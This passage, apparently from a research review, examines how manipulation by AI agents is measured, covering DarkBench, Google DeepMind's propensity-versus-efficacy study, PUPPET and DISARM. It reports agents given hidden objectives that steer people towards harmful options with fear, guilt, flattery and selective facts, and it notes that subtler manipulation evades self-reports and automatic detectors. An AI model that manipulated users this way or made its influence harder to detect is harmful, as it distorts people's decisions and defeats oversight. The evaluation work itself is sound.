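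Wang, Yang and colleagues got a similar result when they ran GPT-4 Turbo on the full film corpus, before selecting likely cases. Only 464 (34%) of the 1,378 flagged dialogues they checked were manipulative. A developer can still use such a classifier to choose which conversations people should read, but its raw count would greatly exaggerate how often the agent manipulates.

### Language models as judges of manipulation

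For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own intentions. They collected one response to each prompt from each of 14 models. Three of those models then labelled every response, including their own. The average rate of dark patterns was 48%, but the prompts were adversarial and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so this figure doesn't estimate how often people meet such patterns in current chatbots.

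Three human annotators also labelled 1,680 of the conversations. The judges' kappas with people were:

| Pattern | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful generation (writing dangerous content) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| User retention (posing as a friend) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Sneaking (changing the meaning of text the user wants rephrased) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
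| Brand bias | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The overall figures are good partly because they include harmful generation, which is easy to recognise and isn't really manipulation of the user. Raw agreement would also be misleading. Gemini's sycophancy labels matched people's 89% of the time because most responses weren't sycophantic, but it flagged only 35% of the responses that people had marked as sycophantic.

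Sneaking has the highest rate of any pattern in the benchmark, at 79%. The published agreement figures imply that people found it in about 52% of the conversations they checked, while Claude found it in 50% of the same conversations, Gemini in 67% and GPT-4o in 75%. The 79% is therefore probably too high by human standards, and using only one judge could have produced a very different rate.

Judge models may also favour models from their own family. Kran and colleagues found that Gemini rated Gemini models' responses as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did. Using three judges was a sensible way to reduce this problem, but it doesn't remove errors that all three share.

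Akbulut and colleagues also used a model judge to label their eight cues. They checked it against labels that crowd workers, experts and their own team gave to 499 model responses. They used the judge only in their public policy experiments because those responses were about public policy.

*CogManip* (2026) extends automatic testing to longer conversations, with 13 models and 13,000 four-turn dialogues. It scores 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10 and adds an index of how well the user resists. But the user is another language model, so the index may not show how well people would resist.

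### Whether people notice

Researchers can also ask people who talked to the agent whether it "tried to pressure me" or "was dishonest". People know whether they felt pressured, but they often can't tell whether the agent was honest without checking its claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied.

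If manipulation has to be covert, someone who reports it has at least partly noticed it, so an agent that manipulates well should get low manipulation scores in self-reports. When a new version scores lower on "tried to pressure me", it may have become fairer or just subtler. This matters less for open manipulation such as guilt-tripping, which people can notice. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study did rate plain ChatGPT as more manipulative than the version that planned ahead, so the ratings can distinguish between agents, even if it isn't clear what people were reacting to.

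In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people rated several options before and after talking to an AI agent. The manipulative agents, which had hidden objectives, moved people's preferences towards harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Agents that were also given established manipulation strategies did no more harm, though a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

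This result is a problem for cue labels as well as self-reports. An agent might steer people just by choosing which facts to mention, without using guilt, fear or false urgency. But the agents with only a hidden objective may still have used those tactics without being told to, as the models in ChatbotManip often did. Labelling the transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

A change in preferences doesn't prove that people failed to notice the influence, since someone can recognise a sales pitch and still buy. To measure noticing, researchers need to ask the same question of people who talked to an agent with a hidden aim and people who talked to a neutral one. Suppose 40% of the first group and 35% of the second say that the agent was pushing them towards something. Signal detection theory measures how well people can tell the difference by converting both shares to standard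 deviations of a normal distribution and subtracting:

$$d' = z(0.40) - z(0.35) \approx -0.25 + 0.39 = 0.14$$

A value of 0 means that people can't tell the agents apart, so these people barely noticed a difference between them. Reporting only the 40% would make them seem far more perceptive.

The wording and timing of the question matter too, because asking about hidden aims can make people suspicious of any agent. Shen and colleagues started their study with unrelated questions to make its purpose less obvious, and afterwards asked participants to rate the agent and describe the conversation in their own words. An open question like this, asked before any mention of manipulation, lets people report a hidden aim without suggesting one.

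## Whether manipulative wording predicts an effect on people

In a study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how closely manipulative wording is related to its effect on people. They distinguish a model's propensity, the rate at which it produces manipulative cues, from its efficacy, the extent to which it changes people's beliefs or actions. If propensity predicted efficacy, developers could estimate how dangerous a model is from its transcripts, without experimenting on people.

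### Three conditions in three domains

The study had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each did one task, on public policy, finance or health. Within each domain, the researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- **Cues requested.** The model had a goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
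- **Goal only.** The model had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate.
- **Cards.** Participants read short written arguments for the goal on static cards, with no AI.

The cards are a demanding control because they are also written to persuade. Comparing the model with the cards measures only its effect beyond that of reading a few arguments.

In the policy task, people rated their support for a proposal, such as ending tax breaks for private schools, from 0 to 100 before and after. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health task, they rated their preference between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects.

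Each task then offered two actions:

| | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Ask to consult a financial adviser | Invest a $1 bonus in the chosen strategy |
| Health | Ask to consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants believed that they were giving up real money.

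Some of these actions are better signs of persuasion than others. A careful person who doubted the AI's advice might also ask for an adviser. The petition always matched the participant's final view, and the study counted only signatures that supported the model's goal. The signature of someone who changed sides could therefore be counted even if they were no more willing to sign petitions than before, so the petition isn't fully independent of the belief measures.

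### From a rating to an odds ratio

The study measures belief change in two ways, depending on where the person started. Someone who initially opposed the goal counts as "flipped" if they cross the midpoint of 50. Anyone else counts as "strengthened" if they move at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale. For example, a person who starts at 60 and talks to a model arguing in favour would have to reach 80 to count as strengthened.

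Under these thresholds, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a much larger move from 5 to 45 does not.

The researchers then express each result as an odds ratio relative to the cards. In finance, 316 people with the cue-prompted model strengthened their belief and 328 did not. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{316/328}{99/489} \approx \frac{0.963}{0.202} \approx 4.76$$

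The 95% interval is 3.65 to 6.21. The shares of people who strengthened their belief were 49% and 17%, so they were about 2.9 times as likely to do so, not 4.76 times.

The odds ratio also depends heavily on how persuasive the cards were. In health, the cue-prompted model strengthened belief in 59% of people, a larger share than in finance, but its odds ratio was only 1.04 because the cards strengthened it in 58%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The model's higher odds ratio in finance is therefore partly due to less persuasive cards.

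### How well the judge recognised cues

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language-model judge check the policy conversations for the eight cues. They validated the judge on 499 replies from 271 conversations. Crowd workers alone gave these replies 5,401 annotations.

The judge was less accurate on harder replies. On clear examples, labelled by two to five outside experts, its accuracy was 0.948, its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 0.928, and its recall (the share of real cues it found) was 0.938. The researchers also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with up to 100 for each cue. Two people labelled each of these replies, and the judge's accuracy fell to 0.573 and its precision to 0.699.

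The harder set is probably the better guide to how reliable flags are in practice, because it consists of replies that a judge had picked out. If only 70% of flags are right, a measured cue rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 21%, ignoring any cues the judge missed.

Domain experts also relabelled a few of the hard cases. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do. They may be right, but 0.15 is close to chance, and the experts saw only a small sample.

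There is better evidence that the judge rarely flags ordinary text. The researchers generated conversations between the model and simulated participants who varied in expertise and resistance. When the model's only task was to help the participants decide, the judge found cues in 1.9% of the model's replies.

There is less reason to trust simulated participants as a substitute for people. The model's cue rate with them was 64.5% when the researchers requested cues and 22.3% when they did not, both more than twice the rate with real participants. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They were also free to prompt the model more aggressively when no person would see the results, so the two sets of rates may not be strictly comparable.

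### More than three times the cues

In conversations with real participants, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers requested them and in 8.8% when they did not. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning.

The difference in effects was much smaller. These are the percentages of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the published counts:

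| | Cues requested | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened* | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
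| Health: belief strengthened* | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped* | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

After correction for multiple tests, the two AI conditions differed significantly on three of the twelve outcomes (marked with asterisks), none of which concerns an action. They didn't differ significantly on any outcome in policy, the only domain with measured cue rates.

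Health is the main exception. The cue-prompted model flipped more beliefs than either the goal-only model or the cards, while the goal-only model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety restrictions on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the information it was given, and participants did find it repetitive. The instruction to use cues may have worked by making the conversation livelier or through the cues themselves, but it is hard to tell which without cue labels for the health conversations.

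The researchers conclude that using more cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful, and that propensity and efficacy need separate tests. Their results support this, but not the stronger claim that requesting cues makes no difference. The cue-prompted model was ahead of the goal-only model on all twelve outcomes, though in several cases by less than one percentage point. When strengthened and flipped beliefs are combined, its lead was 2 points in policy, 5 in finance and 11 in health, and 6 points over all three domains, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 8.

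The policy result is also less precise than it looks. The 95% interval for the 2-point lead runs from about −2 to 6, and about 70% of the cue-prompted model's replies contained no cue. Suppose the instruction affected beliefs only through the cues, and that the effect was proportional to the cue rate. Going from no cues at all to a cue in every reply would then change the share of people whose beliefs moved by

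$$\frac{2.0}{0.303 - 0.088} \approx 9 \text{ percentage points}$$

with an interval from about −9 to 28. So cues could be useless or quite powerful, and the experiment would have looked much the same.

The smaller trial in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, where adding psychological strategies to a hidden objective did no more harm, gives a similar picture. The shares of decisions in which participants switched to a harmful option were:

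| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different values for the first two financial figures, 35.8% and 62.3%, without explaining the discrepancy. Each financial group had fewer than 40 people, so the trial could easily have missed a ten-point difference between the two manipulative agents.

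Counting cues would also have missed the agent's most common strategy, "pleasure induction", which means making the user feel good. The agent used it in 30% of its replies about financial decisions and 46% of those about emotional ones. The eight cues include guilt but nothing like pleasure induction, and guilt trips appeared in only 2% and 5% of those replies, respectively.

### Fear, guilt and doubt

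Akbulut and colleagues also correlated the presence of each common cue in individual policy conversations with the four outcomes. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Othering and maligning, and casting doubt on a person's environment (such as the news media), were associated with more belief change. These are the corrected results, published after the researchers found a data-filtering error in the original version.

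It would be tempting to conclude that fear and guilt backfire. But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the individual cues, and the model may have chosen its cues in response to how the conversation was going. Suppose it resorts to fear mostly when people resist. In this invented example, the appeal has no effect on anyone:

| | 100 receptive people | 100 resistant people |
|---|---|---|
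| Number who hear a fear appeal | 20 | 60 |
| Share who change their view, with or without the appeal | 60% | 20% |

Of the 80 people who hear the fear appeal, 24 (30%) change their view, compared with 56 (47%) of the 120 who don't hear it. The appeal looks harmful to persuasion only because the model uses it on people who are hard to persuade.

The debate topic could also produce a false correlation. Doubts about the media come up more naturally in a debate on funding public broadcasters than in one on railways, and people may have firmer opinions on one topic than the other.

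The researchers present the correlations as exploratory and didn't correct them for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, though the researchers tested fewer because they included only cues with more than 150 observations. With 32 tests, one or two correlations would reach the 5% level by chance. Random mistakes by the judge, however, would weaken real correlations. Establishing whether the cues affect people would require an experiment that randomly assigns them, for instance by having the model appeal to guilt in some conversations and forbidding it to do so in others.

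Even a reliable result might not hold in every country. Efficacy differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, people in India were more likely to take the actions, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

### Whether ratings of the agent reveal its effect

Participants rated the model from 1 to 5 on qualities including helpfulness and balance. The published averages allow a comparison between groups, though not between individuals:

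| | Helpful | Balanced | Belief strengthened or flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, cues requested | 4.24 | 3.50 | 53% |
| Policy, goal only | 4.25 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Finance, cues requested | 4.06 | 3.47 | 56% |
| Finance, goal only | 3.90 | 3.56 | 51% |
| Health, cues requested | 3.16 | 2.64 | 57% |
| Health, goal only | 2.71 | 2.48 | 46% |

Within finance and health, the version that changed more beliefs was also the one people found more helpful. This pattern did not hold across domains. The cue-prompted health model had one of the lowest helpfulness ratings but changed beliefs as often as any other model.

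In the policy domain, people rated the model with extra cues 0.2 points lower for balance and no lower for helpfulness. With almost 1,200 people per group, the drop in balance is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.16 standard deviations. People seem to have noticed a little of the difference in wording but found both versions equally useful.

In the trial with hidden objectives, most participants found the manipulative agents helpful, including 87% of those who discussed financial decisions with the agent that had no list of strategies. Yet that agent moved people towards harmful options in most of their decisions. When asked for feedback, 13% of them (5 people) mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% (11 people) for the agent with strategies. These numbers are small, but the strategies may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more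 effective.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues tested the link between wording and effect more directly by running existing manipulation detectors on conversations with known effects. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing.

In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive. There were five types:

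- making people dependent on the AI
- putting productivity above well-being
- getting people to give up personal data
- selling things
- influencing what people believe about a subject.

Each type had a harmful version and a prosocial one. The harmful version might steer someone asking about investing towards high-risk investments. Half of the conditions also gave the model a profile of the user. Two of the conditions used a neutral assistant, one with the profile and one without.

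At each turn, the software gave the manipulative agent three tactics chosen at random from a list of 17 that included flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. The agent could use one or none of them. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of at least five exchanges.

Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, and by 15.8 in a repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people. These averages ignore the direction of change and cover all conditions, including the neutral ones. Some of the change must be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same slider rating twice. The paper's standardised effect of 0.148 corresponds to a net change of only about 3 points, but that average mixes agents pushing in different directions. Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds of moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01), which is a clearer sign of manipulation.

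The detectors' scores had almost no relation to the size of the change. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from four earlier projects, including *MentalManip*. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Their 95% intervals, roughly ±0.06 with this many conversations, rule out any useful linear relation. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a weak correlation of 0.137.

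This test is somewhat unfair to the detectors because the outcome ignores direction. A clumsy attempt at manipulation that moved someone 20 points the other way counted the same as a success of the same size. But the persuasiveness rating did no better when the researchers took direction into account, with a correlation of 0.095.

They then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript, the belief statement and the initial rating. Predicted and actual changes in rating correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's age, personality and other details made little consistent difference.

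These correlations are much better than the detectors', but they make the models sound more accurate than they were. Predicting that nobody would change gives an average error equal to the average size of the change:

| Prediction | Correlation with actual change | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change for anyone | – | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
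| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |

Only GPT-4o did noticeably better than assuming no change. The models compare more favourably with that assumption under root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Llama and Gemini overestimated the average change by 2 to 3 points, while GPT-4o underestimated it by about 1 point.

Some of the correlation may come from people's initial ratings rather than the conversation. A person who starts at 5 has far more room to move up than down, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again. A model given the initial rating can therefore predict some of the change without using the transcript. Comparing its predictions with ones based on the initial rating alone would show how much the conversation adds.

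Shen and colleagues don't relate participants' ratings of the agent to belief change, but their dataset is public, so others could.

### The same agent with its tactics exposed

An agent's effect on people can also change a great deal when its instructions stay the same. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted the harmful agent from PUPPET and had 488 people ask it for advice. For 238 of them, chosen at random, an interface started labelling the agent's tactics after its third reply. The interface could also highlight the manipulative phrase and explain which hidden incentive the phrase might serve.

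People moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal without the labels and 3.3 points with them. The difference, adjusted for topic, was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). Both groups talked to an agent with the same instructions, so a measure of how manipulative those instructions were would have predicted no difference. The agent's wording may have differed somewhat between the groups, because it was told to back off when people resisted.

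The 15.3 points probably overstate the effect of manipulation. The study had no honest agent for comparison, and Smith and colleagues offered people topics they had initially rated low, so some ratings would have risen anyway. That rise affects both groups equally, so it can't explain the gap between them. But people who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds.

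Ratings of the agent changed in the expected direction. Trust in its good intentions averaged 5.02 out of 7 without the labels and 3.51 with them. A developer who saw only the score without labels would have had no reason to suspect that the agent was working against its users.

The labels came from the agent's record of which tactic it had planned to use. Smith and colleagues had first tried a language-model classifier, but its agreement with two human annotators on 100 replies was close to chance (kappa between 0.010 and 0.106). The annotators agreed with each other only moderately (0.352 to 0.486). An automatic count of tactics would therefore have been unreliable here, whether or not the tactics worked.

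The user's messages were more informative. Annotators coded the messages of everyone who saw the labels, and people who went along with the agent in a larger share of their messages moved further towards its goal (r = 0.28). Directly accusing the agent of manipulation was not reliably related to the direction of change. The analysis is exploratory, and people who were already inclined to agree would resist less. Still, it suggests that a metric should cover the user's messages as well as the agent's.

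### The outcome that the law requires

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a manipulative use of AI only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The harm must result from a decision they would not otherwise have made.

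Cue rates are evidence about the agent's technique, and a change in belief is at most a step towards a decision. Petitions and payments are more direct evidence because they are decisions, and a control group can show that some people would have decided differently. None of these measures shows that the agent impaired anyone's ability to decide, and the stakes were small. In the finance task, about ten more people in every hundred invested their bonus after talking to the model than after reading the cards, but US participants could lose at most 50 cents.
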